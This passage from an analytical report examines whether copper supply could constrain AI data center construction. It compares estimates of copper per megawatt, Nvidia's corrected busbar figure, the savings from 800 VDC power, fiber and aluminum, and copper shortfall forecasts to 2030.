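Builders and analysts most often name power as a limit on data center growth. Roland Berger calls grid connections an ongoing bottleneck for the whole industry. CRU lists transformers, switchgear and grid connections, followed by investors' doubts and local opposition. A Wood Mackenzie executive called copper a "strategic bottleneck", but the firm thinks that "power availability, not price, may ultimately prove the binding constraint" for data centers.

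Nvidia also calls land, power and buildings "a critical constraint", and it is guaranteeing part of the lease and power payments at PORTS-Pike over 20 years. It says the leading AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. So finance is a constraint too, at least for companies like OpenAI.

Transformers are the best test of whether copper is behind the power shortage because they contain so much copper. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that found an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the largest. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the American shortage to last through 2030 because transformers need specialized materials and skilled manual work, and each utility orders its own design. Tariffs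 have made the copper in transformers more expensive, but the scarce material is a special steel used in the cores. Golden reports that the only North American producer can make 240,000 tons of this steel a year, about half of what the continent uses. Steel and labor therefore explain more of the wait than copper does, though copper adds to the price.

These problems are already delaying data centers. In July 2026, the energy research firm Currence estimated that 30–50% of the large-scale capacity due that year would be late, mainly because of power and construction problems (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). That estimate is probably optimistic, because by Currence's own count only 5 of the roughly 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. A large data center typically takes 12–18 months to build, so most of the other 11 gigawatts could hardly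 open by December.

*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Orennia thinks the November 2026 midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned American data center capacity at new risk. That is more than most forecasters expect the whole country to have in 2030, so developers would never have built much of it anyway.

Dylan Patel argues that a shortage of the best gas turbines won't stop builders, because they can use ship engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, and many other power sources. Paying $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment instead of $1,500 would add only a few cents to the cost of running a chip for an hour. Patel expects chips to be the main limit by 2030. New memory factories take about two years to build, and few will be ready before late 2027 or 2028. After that, the limit would be extreme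 ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It produces about 70 a year now and will perhaps produce 100 a year by 2030.

Patel estimates that about 700 EUV machines will be in use by the end of the decade, and that three and a half of them can make enough chips for one gigawatt each year. If the machines made nothing else, they could supply 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Most forecasters expect far less, so EUV machines would limit only a build-out much faster than they expect. Copper would also be a serious concern at that pace. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 6 million tonnes a year, about a sixth of Wood Mackenzie's figure for current world demand.

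Patel also calls labor a "humongous constraint". OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Dwarkesh Patel. At the same ratio, 22 gigawatts under construction at once would need more than 90,000 workers. Dylan Patel expects that higher wages will attract electricians and that factories in Asia will ship more of each data center already assembled. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) finds that shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

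| Input | Approximate wait in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 60 | IEA, via currentclimatedp |
| Largest transformers | 33 | Global Data Center Hub, August 2026 |
| Large transformers, average | 29 | Global Data Center Hub, August 2026 |
| New memory factory | 24 | Dylan Patel, March 2026 |
| Data center construction | 12–18 | Currence, via Patrizio, July 2026 |
| Coolant distribution units | 12 | LiquidStack, on a competitor, 2025 |
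| Silicon carbide devices and microcontrollers | 7–10 | Fusion Worldwide's baseline scenario |

A builder who orders switches and CDUs when construction starts should have them by the time the building is finished, but would wait another year or more for a large transformer. If Fusion Worldwide's lead times are right, some of the delay it expects must come from ordering late.

Growth has continued despite these shortages. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the largest sites belong to the suppliers' most important customers, so smaller builders may have had more trouble getting supplies.

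### When no one has the part to sell

The best reply is that a part's share of the cost doesn't determine how long it takes to get. In Dylan Patel's own example, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and the three and a half EUV machines behind it cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% as much. The machines also last for many years, so their real share of the cost is even smaller, perhaps smaller than copper's. AI companies would gladly pay double for them, but ASML still couldn't make many more, because its suppliers take years to expand.

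Data center companies also wait more than two years for transformers, even though transformers, the building, the cooling and everything else outside the computers together make up less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt. Paying more doesn't always speed up delivery, but a company with enough money can get an earlier place in the queue by ordering before it has a customer. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Smaller developers usually can't afford to order that early, so they are more exposed to long waits.

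A cheap part can limit data center capacity when few companies make it, production takes a long time to expand, designers have no substitute, and there are few other buyers for data centers to outbid. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines meet all four conditions. Copper meets only the second, since mines are slow to open. Silicon carbide devices have several makers and some substitutes, while coolant distribution units (CDUs) have few other buyers, so whether either limits capacity depends largely on how quickly factories can expand.

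Builders buy copper in the form of busway, cable and switchgear, and a factory with a full order book can delay these products even when warehouses hold plenty of the metal. In *Why copper volatility presents a growing challenge for APAC data centres*, Gardiner and Raye (2026) report that price swings and tight supply are affecting procurement and delivery in the Asia-Pacific region as well as costs. Both work for Linesight, a consultancy that helps clients manage such costs.

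For the same reason, it isn't very reassuring that builders seldom name silicon carbide or pumps among their problems. A builder who can't get a power rack reports a shortage of power equipment, whether the manufacturer lacked switches, steel or workers. The waits in the table also leave less time to spare than they seem to. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, according to Dylan Patel, and at that pace even a ten-month wait for switches means ordering them before construction begins.

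## How much copper an AI data center needs

In a May 2025 technical article arguing for 800 VDC, Nvidia overstated the copper needed for rack busbars in a one-gigawatt data center by a factor of 2,500. Nvidia wrote that a one-megawatt rack running on 54 volts needs up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and that the rack busbars of a one-gigawatt data center "could require up to half a million tons of copper" (original wording reprinted in AIwire, 2025). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, so the correct figure is up to 200 tonnes.

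The half-million-ton figure is a mistake, because it works out to 500 tons for each of a thousand racks, and a solid block of copper the size of a rack would weigh only about 15 tons. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, still repeated it in the same passage as the 200-kilogram figure. It also mistakenly assigned to busbars all 64 units of rack height that Nvidia had said power shelves would fill.

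A reader on Nvidia's forum did the multiplication and asked how the company had reached its figure. Another user suggested that Nvidia meant half a million pounds, which is probably right, since 200,000 kilograms is about 441,000 pounds. In January 2026, the financial news site investingLive reported that Forbes had recently revived Nvidia's original claim, that it was circulating in research notes, and that it was still on Nvidia's website (reposted by the blogger birdwatcher, 2026, in *Шизопроводность*). Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* credits Adam Button with questioning the claim and also suggests that someone swapped pounds for tons.

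Nvidia has since changed the figure to 200,000 kilograms (200 tonnes). The update note on the page mentions new partners and branding but not the copper correction. Nvidia also kept its conclusion that current power distribution "isn't sustainable" at gigawatt scale, although the new figure is a tiny fraction of the original. At $12,500 a tonne, 200 tonnes of copper costs $2.5 million, in a data center that costs about $44 billion. Bontigui and colleagues give the right quantity, "hundreds of tons", but still describe the cost as brutal. Space and heat inside the rack are better reasons to move away from 54-volt power distribution.

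If builders added 20 gigawatts a year, the busbars would need 4,000 tonnes of copper a year at the corrected figure. At the mistaken figure of half a million tons per gigawatt, they would need 10 million tons a year, more than a third of the world's refined copper, and copper would certainly limit construction.

### From the rack to the whole site

Most of a data center's copper is outside the racks. *Copper in Data Centers* (2023), by the Copper Development Association, an American trade group, estimates that one of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks contains just over 300 kilograms of copper, from busbars to data cables. That is about 2.5 tonnes per megawatt. The rest of the site also uses copper in transformers, switchgear, thick power cables, grounding wire and cooling equipment. For the whole facility, Tom's Hardware's *AI data-centre buildout pushes copper toward shortages, analysts warn*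 gives industry estimates of 27 to 33 tonnes per megawatt. The 0.2 tonnes of busbar in Nvidia's example would be 0.6–0.7% of that.

The lower figure, 27 tonnes per megawatt, predates the AI boom. Fastmarkets' *DeepSeek, data centers and copper demand* traces it to a data center that Microsoft opened in Chicago in 2009, which took an estimated 2,177 tonnes of copper. That estimate was probably converted from short tons. The blogger warnajith (2010), in *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center*, reported 2,400 tons of copper, and 2,400 American short tons is 2,177 tonnes.

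The tonnage is therefore plausible, but the tonnage per megawatt depends on which power figure is used. The site's critical power, roughly the power available to the computers, was 60 megawatts. The first phase accounted for only 30 of those megawatts, and Microsoft had prepared the rest for later growth. It expected the whole facility to draw 1.22 times as much power as the computers.

- First phase only: 2,177 ÷ 30 = 73 tonnes per megawatt
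- Full critical power: 2,177 ÷ 60 = 36 tonnes per megawatt
- Full facility load: 2,177 ÷ (60 × 1.22) = 30 tonnes per megawatt

The figure of 27 tonnes per megawatt requires a site of about 80 megawatts, which doesn't match any of these. Tom's Hardware also cites a case study by the mining company BHP of a site in the 80-megawatt class with more than 2,000 tonnes of copper. This appears to be the same Chicago building, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

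A ratio from 2009 could easily be wrong for a modern AI site. Two-thirds of the Chicago data center was designed for servers in shipping containers, and racks then drew only a few kilowatts. The Copper Development Association's range of 20–40 tonnes per megawatt is also based on racks that draw less power than modern AI racks. The association and a consulting firm interviewed more than 150 people in the industry between October 2022 and February 2023, and estimated about 400 kilograms of copper for each rack, including its share of the building. Typical racks drew 10 to 20 kilowatts at the time, so 0.4 tonnes divided by 0.01–0.02 megawatts gives 20–40 tonnes per megawatt. The same 400 kilograms for a 120-kilowatt rack would be only 3.3 tonnes per megawatt. That is certainly too low, because a 120-kilowatt rack needs much heavier cables and transformers, but it shows that the old range does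 not automatically apply to dense racks.

The association's two breakdowns of where the copper is used also don't agree very well. The breakdown by equipment type puts 8% in power systems and 14% in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The breakdown by end use puts 75% in power distribution and 3% in plumbing and air conditioning.

In January 2026, Yergin and colleagues made the most detailed recent estimate by adding up the copper in each component, including spares, of several kinds of data center.

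| Type of site | Tonnes of copper per megawatt |
|---|---|
| AI training, China | 47 |
| AI training, elsewhere | 39 |
| Hyperscale, general computing | 36 |
| Enterprise and leased | 32 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 21 |

Much of the spread comes from redundancy. A cryptocurrency mine can switch off when a transformer fails, so it has no backup equipment. An AI training site usually has two separate power paths and one more of each essential unit than it needs, and Chinese operators often install twice the equipment. Servers account for 2–7 tonnes of copper per megawatt and switchgear for less than one, so most of the copper is in wiring, cooling and the rest of the power system. BHP, Rio Tinto, Freeport-McMoRan and other mining companies supported the study, as did Google and Trafigura, although S&P Global says the analysis is its own.

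Builders could cut some of that redundancy. Bontigui and colleagues report that Google and Meta replaced the central UPS years ago with small batteries in the racks, and that Meta is probably leaving out backup generators at new sites. But by Yergin and colleagues' figures, UPS units account for at most 0.8 tonnes of copper per megawatt and other backup power for at most 1.4, so the saving would be small. CRU expects the plates, tubes and manifolds used in liquid cooling to increase the copper needed in each rack, while Yergin and colleagues think the switch from air cooling will hardly change the copper needed per megawatt.

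Wood Mackenzie's estimates are lower. The firm expects data centers to take about 700,000 tonnes of copper in total by 2030 for the building and its internal power systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn’t an asset story. It’s a grid story* (2026) puts current additions at 15–20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, five years of additions would total 75–100 gigawatts, which implies 7–9 tonnes of copper per megawatt, less than half the 20 tonnes the firm has used elsewhere.

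The gap may arise because the estimates count different equipment. In the 2026 study, Wood Mackenzie finds that generators, batteries and other on-site power equipment double the metal in a facility, and adding the grid brings the total to three or four times the original. Doubling 7–9 gives 14–18, close to 20, but this is only a rough check because the multiples cover aluminum as well as copper. The French equipment maker Schneider Electric has suggested a much higher figure of 66 tonnes per megawatt, but that includes the copper for refits over the building's life.

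The Copper Development Association also says that a large AI data center can use "up to 50,000 tons" of copper, but doesn't give the site's capacity. Shane Mullins of the research firm Industrial Info applies that figure to a one-gigawatt site, which works out to 50 tons per megawatt, more than Yergin and colleagues' figure for China. A 100-megawatt site would also count as hyperscale, but there 50,000 tons would mean an absurd 500 tons per megawatt.

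For a site without its own power plant, a reasonable middle estimate is 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, with a range of 20 to 40. The evidence is limited because several of the publications repeat the Chicago figure or the association's range, and none gives a measured total for a recently built AI campus.

### Annual copper demand

The calculation has only two inputs:

annual copper = megawatts added per year × tonnes per megawatt

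Building 20 gigawatts of data centers a year at 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt would take 600,000 tonnes a year, or about 2% of world demand for refined copper, which is roughly 28 million tonnes. At the same rate, AI sites alone, at 8–22 gigawatts a year, would take 240,000–660,000 tonnes, or 0.9–2.4%.

Gartner's higher figures, which cover all data centers, imply about 37 gigawatts of additions a year. These would still need only 1.1 million tonnes of copper a year at 30 tonnes per megawatt, or 1.5 million at 40, which is around 4–5% of current demand.

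Some of this demand already exists. If builders now add 15–20 gigawatts a year, they already use 450,000–600,000 tonnes of copper a year at the same intensity, supplied by mines and scrap yards. Going from 20 gigawatts a year to 37 would take about 500,000 more tonnes a year. Annual copper demand depends on how much capacity builders add that year, so it stays level if they keep adding the same amount.

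### Why published estimates differ

Most published estimates of data centers' copper demand in about 2030 range from 0.2 to 1.1 million tonnes a year, though a few are higher. S&P Global's *AI-driven copper boom 'overhyped'* (2024) collected several early estimates from the banks Macquarie and JPMorgan, the trader Trafigura and the research group Bloomberg Intelligence. MINING.COM's *AI data centers to worsen copper shortage* reported an August 2025 estimate from BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm.

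| Forecaster | Million tonnes a year | Tonnes per megawatt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie, 2024 | 0.2 | 4.2 | Increase by 2030 |
| Macquarie, early 2025 | 0.33–0.42 | about 10, implied | Use by 2030 |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | 0.4 on average, 0.57 at the 2028 peak | not given | Use over ten years |
| JPMorgan, 2024 | 0.25–0.9 | 20–40 | Increase by 2030 |
| Trafigura, 2024 | up to 1.0 | not given | Increase by 2030 |
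| Sprott, via Tom's Hardware | 1.1 | not given | Use in 2030 |
| CRU, 2026 | 1.5 | not given | Copper and aluminum, 2030 |
| Yergin and colleagues, 2026 | 1.8 | 21–47 | Use in 2030, with power lines and renewable generation |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2024 | 2.0 | 20–40 | Increase by 2030 |

Much of the spread comes from how much copper each estimate assumes per megawatt. At 20 gigawatts a year, copper demand would be 84,000 tonnes using Macquarie's original 4.2 tonnes per megawatt and 780,000 tonnes using Yergin and colleagues' 39. Macquarie chose a low figure because it expected optical fiber to replace copper for moving data. But 4.2 tonnes is less than twice what the Copper Development Association finds in an Nvidia rack alone, which leaves very little for the building's transformers, cables and cooling.

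Macquarie's 2024 figures are also hard to reconcile. At 4.2 tonnes per megawatt, 200,000 tonnes of copper is enough for 48 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice what builders now add in a year. Either the bank included copper that its per-megawatt figure excludes, or the 200,000 tonnes covers several years of construction.

Forecasts differ just as much in how much capacity will be built, which sometimes hides their differences in copper per megawatt. For its 2025 estimate, Macquarie assumed that data centers would grow from 77 gigawatts in 2023 to 334 in 2030, according to Fastmarkets. That is an average of 37 gigawatts a year, so if its midpoint of 375,000 tonnes is an annual figure, each megawatt takes about 10 tonnes. JLL forecasts 97 gigawatts over five years, about half as much construction per year. At 20 tonnes per megawatt, that would require almost the same annual tonnage.

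JPMorgan's range reflects uncertainty about both copper use per megawatt and growth in data center power. Its analysts assumed 20–40 tonnes per megawatt and estimated an increase of 250,000–500,000 tonnes if data center power grows by 15% a year, or 400,000–900,000 tonnes if it grows by 20%. Bloomberg Intelligence used the same intensities but expected 2 million tonnes, which would require 50–100 gigawatts of extra construction a year. No forecast of data center capacity to 2030 comes close to that, so the figure is either far too high or includes a lot of copper outside the sites.

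Yergin and colleagues' estimate is higher than those in the middle of the table mostly because it includes copper used outside the data centers. They expect builders to add 28 gigawatts in 2030. Even if every site were an AI training site outside China, that would take 28,000 megawatts × 39 tonnes per megawatt = 1.1 million tonnes. Most of the other 0.7 million tonnes in their estimate must be in the power lines and renewable plants that they assign to data centers. For 2040, they report that 1.0 million of the 2.5 million tonnes is outside the data centers. A forecaster who also counted the grid's copper under power networks would count it twice, so Yergin and colleagues subtract it there.

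CRU's central forecast of 1.5 million tonnes includes aluminum as well as copper. Its forecasts range from 1.1 million tonnes if construction is weaker than expected to 1.9 million if it booms. CRU expects copper to remain more than half of the total, so the copper part of the central forecast should be between 0.75 and 1.5 million tonnes. That is probably closer to Sprott's figure than to the one from Yergin and colleagues.

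Some figures for past copper use are just as uncertain. The Copper Development Association estimated that North American data centers used 217,000 tonnes in 2020. Yergin and colleagues estimated that only 7 gigawatts of capacity were added worldwide that year, so even if North America had built all of it, each megawatt would have taken 31 tonnes. The association's figure includes upgrades to existing sites, which may partly explain why the result is so high. The association concedes that its total, 7–8% of American copper use, might seem high, and that the AI boom has probably made its forecasts too low.

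Estimates that count only the copper used on site are the most useful for judging whether copper could delay the data centers themselves. At 20–40 tonnes per megawatt and 8–22 gigawatts of new capacity a year, AI data centers would need 0.16 to 0.88 million tonnes of copper a year, no more than about 3% of current world demand.

### Copper savings from 800 VDC

Builders are already trying to use less copper. The figure they hear most often is Nvidia's claim that distributing power at 800 volts DC takes 45% less copper than at 415 volts AC. Nvidia applies this figure to row-level distribution, the busways and cables that carry power across the hall to the racks. It doesn't cover transformers, grounding, cooling equipment, servers or data cables, or the busbar inside the rack, where the percentage saving is much larger but there is little copper to save.

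Nvidia's other claim, that the same conductor can carry 85% more power, is the same saving seen from the other side, because 1 ÷ 1.85 = 0.54. The 45% is a little more than the 40% or so that the currents alone imply. To reach it, the AC system needs a further disadvantage, such as a power factor of 0.9. The power factor is the share of an AC circuit's volts times amperes that delivers useful power, and at 0.9 each of the three AC conductors for a 600-kilowatt load has to carry 927 amperes instead of 835, against 750 in each of the two DC conductors:

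1 − (2 × 750) ÷ (3 × 927) = 46%

Modern server power supplies usually exceed 0.9, so 40% may be closer for a well-designed hall. In *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, the Reuters columnist Home cites a higher figure from Nvidia, which says the same wire gauge can carry 157% more power. That would mean 61% less copper. The result evidently depends a lot on which wires Nvidia compares.

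CRU overstates the saving when it says the change could reduce "total copper requirements" by around 45%. Published breakdowns don't list row-level conductors separately, but if we assume they hold a third of the copper at a site that uses 30 tonnes per megawatt, a 45% saving on them would be 4.5 tonnes per megawatt, or 15% of the total.

Most sites won't get even that saving before 2030. In the first two phases that Bontigui and colleagues describe, power racks convert AC to DC only at the row. The busway feeding the row still carries AC, so its copper stays, and the 800-volt section is only a short run of cable to the neighboring racks. The row-level saving comes when a central rectifier sends DC through the whole hall, which they expect from late 2028 or 2029. That step also removes some AC switchgear and floor distribution units, but the transformers stay. Solid-state transformers should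 come later.

### Optical links and aluminum

Optical fiber is likely to save copper sooner. Yergin and colleagues estimate that replacing the copper cables between racks with fiber could save 4–5 tonnes per megawatt, or roughly 10–17% of the copper at a site that uses 30–40 tonnes per megawatt. Builders can do this without changing the power system, and many already have. Copper links inside the rack are harder to replace. CRU expects optical connections to move closer to the chips, but an entire Nvidia rack holds only about 2.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, which limits the remaining saving.

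Aluminum could replace more copper in principle. It has about 60% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminum conductor needs 1.67 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same loss. But it is also less than a third as dense, and the thicker conductor weighs only half as much:

(1 ÷ 0.6) × (2.7 ÷ 8.96) = 0.50

Half a tonne of aluminum can therefore replace a tonne of copper wherever there is room for it. Yergin and colleagues say buyers have traditionally considered aluminum seriously when copper cost 3.5 to 4 times as much per tonne, but they think this rule has become less reliable. With copper at $12,500 a tonne, aluminum would have to cost less than about $3,100–3,600 a tonne to meet that threshold.

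Sources differ on how far aluminum can replace copper in AI data centers. Yergin and colleagues report that copper is "non-negotiable" inside dense AI halls, because aluminum needs thicker cables, which take up space and block airflow. Egest Balla, who follows wire and cable at CRU, told Tom's Hardware that small and mid-sized operators were starting to consider aluminum conductors, and thought that Meta and Google might follow. Both can be right, because the long cables between a transformer and the hall have more space around them than a busbar between servers does.

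Data centers already use plenty of aluminum, but mostly in cooling systems, racks and enclosures rather than as a conductor. Wood Mackenzie finds that cooling systems take about 55% of the aluminum inside a facility, and racks and enclosures about 25%. The remaining fifth covers everything else, including busways, so a forecast of rising aluminum use doesn't necessarily mean that builders are giving up copper.

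If fiber saved 4.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt at every new site, and aluminum replaced a tenth of the rest, copper use would fall from 30 tonnes per megawatt to about 23. Building 20 gigawatts a year would then take 460,000 tonnes instead of 600,000. Building 26 gigawatts a year instead of 20 would cancel that saving, so the pace of construction matters at least as much as these design changes.

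Forecasters treat the savings differently. CRU includes falling intensity in its forecasts, and its low case assumes both weak construction and larger savings. Yergin and colleagues keep the intensity of each type of site constant across their scenarios, so their range for 2040, from 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes, leaves out one of the main uncertainties. Ruilin Wang, an S&P Global analyst who later contributed to that study, pointed out in 2024 that electric vehicles had tended to need less copper as their technology advanced. Wang told S&P Global that an estimate of data center copper made that year "may not be valid three to four years later".

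## Copper supply to 2030 and what the shortfall forecasts assume

The large copper shortages in the headlines are forecasts for 2035, 2040 or 2050. For the next few years, forecasts range from a small surplus in 2027 to a shortage that could begin in 2028. AI data centers would need no more than about 3% of the copper the world uses now, so their supply depends on how short the whole market gets by 2030 and how far the price has to rise.

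### How forecasters calculate a shortfall

The basic sum is simple:

shortfall = demand − (mined copper + recycled copper)

Yergin and colleagues explain their calculations more fully than most forecasters do. They estimate demand by multiplying the number of things the world will buy by the copper in each. A conventional car contains about 25 kilograms, for example, and an electric one 2.9 times as much. They forecast that total demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. AI and data centers account for 2 million of the extra 14 million tonnes, so the study would still show a large shortfall if AI did not grow.

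The forecast for mined copper starts with the production plans of existing mines and assumes that disruptions will remove 4–6% of each year's output. It then adds new projects, weighted by the chance that each will open: 90–100% for committed projects, 65% for probable ones and 40% for possible ones. A possible mine designed for 200,000 tonnes a year therefore counts as 80,000. Forecast mined supply rises from 23 million tonnes in 2025 to 27 million in 2030, then falls to 22 million in 2040 as old mines run down.

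Recycled copper here means metal from worn-out products, not factory offcuts, which go straight back into production and add nothing to the total. Recyclers now recover about half of the copper in discarded goods. Yergin and colleagues assume they will recover 66% by 2040, which raises this supply from 4 million tonnes to 10 million. The shortfall in 2040 is then 42 − (22 + 10) = 10 million tonnes.

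The study is inconsistent about what the 22 million tonnes of mined copper includes. Its summary describes it as supply "without new mine development", but according to the notes to its charts, it includes the weighted projects. If the summary is right, the 10 million tonnes is the amount that new mines have to produce, and they have 14 years to do it. The study's discussion of its project list supports the notes, which would mean that the gap remains even after many new mines have opened.

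This calculation doesn't include the copper price. Yergin and colleagues test prices separately and find that at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne, only about 60% of new projects would be profitable for investors who want a 15% return. At the end of November 2026 the price was about a quarter higher, so more of those projects should now be worth building.

### How the gap closes

A deficit in a single year can really happen, because buyers can draw on stocks. If the world uses 300,000 tonnes more than it refines, warehouses end the year with 300,000 tonnes less. But nobody keeps 10 million tonnes of spare copper, so a higher price has to close a gap of that size. Roughly:

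price rise ≈ gap as a share of demand ÷ (response of demand + response of supply)

Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% rise in price makes buyers use 2% less copper and raises supply by 1%. The price responses of demand and supply are then 0.2 and 0.1, and a 10% price rise closes a 3% gap between them. Both responses are weak in the first few months and strengthen over the years as buyers redesign products and mining companies build mines.

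Scrap supply can respond sooner than mine supply. If the 4 million tonnes recovered each year is half of the copper in discarded goods, raising the recovery rate from 50% to 55% would add 400,000 tonnes a year. Yergin and colleagues agree that scrap supply responds more to price than mining does, although dealers can't collect cables still in use.

So a projected gap measures how much copper new mines, scrap, substitutes and buyers who give up must find between them.

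### What the main forecasters expect

The International Copper Study Group, an organization of copper-producing and copper-using countries, forecasts only the current year and the next, a much shorter period than the other forecasts cover. In October 2026 it expected surpluses of 104,000 tonnes in 2026 and 368,000 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Copper Demand Could Exceed Supply by 20 Million Metric Tons in 2050* (2026).

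| Forecaster | Demand, million tonnes | Projected gap | 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study Group, October 2026 | not given | none | Surplus of 368,000 tonnes in 2027 |
| BloombergNEF, October 2026 | 46 in 2050 | 20 million tonnes in 2050 | Shortage could begin in 2028 |
| IEA, July 2026 | not given | 25% of mined supply in 2035 | not given |
| Wood Mackenzie | 42.7 in 2035 | Over 8 million tonnes of new mines and 3.5 million of scrap needed by 2035 | not given |
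| Yergin and colleagues, January 2026 | 42 in 2040 | 10 million tonnes in 2040 | Roughly balanced in 2030, implied |

The last entry is inferred from two of the study's figures. S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) reports that total production peaks at 33 million tonnes in 2030, which is consistent with 27 million from mines and about 6 million from scrap. If demand grows at a steady rate from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, it reaches about 32 million in 2030. The study behind the most widely quoted shortfall therefore implies that supply will meet demand in 2030 and that nearly all of the shortfall comes after that year.

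BloombergNEF is more pessimistic about the near term. For 2050, it forecasts a shortfall equal to 44% of demand, with supply of only 26 million tonnes, less than the world uses today. The firm thinks $332 billion of investment in mines would close the gap. That is a lot of money for the mining industry, but about the price of 7.5 gigawatts of AI data centers at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt.

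The firm's figure for the 2030 gap isn't public, but a rough estimate can assume that the gap grows evenly from zero in 2027. If it reaches 20 million tonnes in 2050, it would be 2.6 million tonnes in 2030. *How Data Centers Are Fueling a Global Copper Crunch*, a summary of a BloombergNEF podcast, gives a gap of 6 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 2.3 million in 2030. Either figure would be about 8% of demand.

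With the illustrative responses above, an 8% gap would raise the price by about 27%, from $12,000 a tonne to a little over $15,000, which is about what buyers already paid in September 2026. If the responses were half as strong, the price would have to reach about $18,400. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, the copper for a megawatt of data center capacity would then cost about $190,000 more than at $12,000 a tonne, or 0.4% of what the megawatt costs to build.

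Wood Mackenzie's forecast is higher than the others mainly because it starts higher. Its demand grows by 8.2 million tonnes to 42.7 million, which implies a starting figure of 34.5 million, compared with 28 million for Yergin and colleagues. The higher figure probably includes scrap that factories melt down without refining. Growth per year is similar in the two forecasts. The new mines and scrap that Wood Mackenzie calls for total more than 11.5 million tonnes, over 3 million more than the growth in demand, and the difference presumably replaces output from aging mines. AI affects the forecast mostly through the grid, where data centers raise copper demand to 1.1 million tonnes a year by 2030. Neither Wood Mackenzie's announcement nor BloombergNEF's public summary gives a copper price, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall a higher price would close.

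The IEA compares demand in 2035 with expected output from the mines that companies have already built or proposed. ANI's *Copper Supply Deficit 25% by 2035* (2026) quotes the agency's current estimate, a 25% deficit in mined copper "under today's policy settings". A year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, the IEA expected mines to meet about 70% of demand in 2035, leaving a gap of about 30%. If the agency measured both in the same way, the gap has shrunk, as expected, since higher prices lead companies to propose more mines.

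### How earlier forecasts turned out

Wood Mackenzie forecast a refined copper deficit of 304,000 tonnes for 2025 and a wider one for 2026. In October 2025, the International Copper Study Group estimated a 2025 surplus of 178,000 tonnes, according to Reuters. The two figures differ by 482,000 tonnes, or about 1.7% of world use. The Study Group's figure wasn't final, and copper prices reached a 16-month high that month, so Wood Mackenzie may have been right that buyers found the market tight. But if there was a deficit, it didn't stop anyone from building data centers.

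The Study Group has had trouble with its own forecasts too. These are its successive estimates for 2026:

| Forecast date | Expected balance for 2026, tonnes |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 209,000 surplus |
| October 2025 | 150,000 deficit |
| April 2026 | 96,000 surplus |
| October 2026 | 104,000 surplus |

The first reversal followed accidents at large mines in Indonesia, Chile and Congo. The second came from slower growth in demand and more recycled copper, according to Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026). Monthly estimates vary even more. The Study Group estimated a deficit of 51,000 tonnes for July 2026 (Eastmoney, *国际铜业研究小组最新报告*, 2026) and a surplus of 132,000 tonnes for August (Eastmoney, *国际铜研究组织*, 2026). The change between the two months was larger than the surplus it expects for the whole year.

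Errors of this size are unavoidable. Wood Mackenzie is considering whether to assume that mines will lose 6% of their output to disruptions each year instead of 5%, a difference of 250,000–300,000 tonnes. A forecast deficit or surplus of 100,000 tonnes means that the forecaster expects the market to be about balanced.

Other forecasters also overestimated the shortage. Benchmark's *Grasberg supply shock to plunge refined copper market into deficit in 2026* estimated that the accident at Grasberg, a giant Indonesian mine, would reduce copper supply by 278,000 tonnes in 2025 and 313,000 in 2026, and predicted a steep deficit in 2026. According to S&P Global, the Russian mining company Nornickel expected a deficit of 118,000 tonnes that year and now expects a surplus of 250,000. Tight ore supplies had reduced refined output more slowly than Nornickel expected, while scrap and new smelters had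 increased it.

BloombergNEF has pushed back the start of its forecast copper shortage. In December 2025 it announced a structural deficit "from 2025 onwards" (BloombergNEF, 2025), although *Copper's next shortage is structural, not hype*, a MINING.COM article about the same outlook, gave the start as 2026. Ten months later the firm forecast that the shortage would start in 2028, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Copper surplus masks looming $332B mine shortfall* (2026) reports that the firm expects enough refined metal until 2027. Its estimate of the long-run gap changed little, rising from 19 million to 20 million tonnes.

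The firm's similar forecasts for several other metals have been too pessimistic, which is a further reason for caution. BloombergNEF's *Transition Metals Outlook 2026* says that the acute shortfalls forecast a few years ago "have largely eased, except for copper". The previous edition projected deficits in three materials, and this one projects a deficit only in copper. Copper could well be a real exception, because copper mines take unusually long to open.

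The shortfall forecasts were right about weak mine output, though. In October 2025 the Study Group expected mine output to grow 2.3% in 2026, according to SMM's *ICSG*. *Kupfer* (Szombathy, 2026), citing figures from the German bank IKB, reports that output fell by 0.9% in the first eight months. The forecast deficit still didn't occur, because buyers used less copper than expected and recyclers supplied more. By April 2026 the Study Group expected use to grow by only 1.6% that year, according to SMM's *ICSG* (2026).

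### Mines and smelters in 2026

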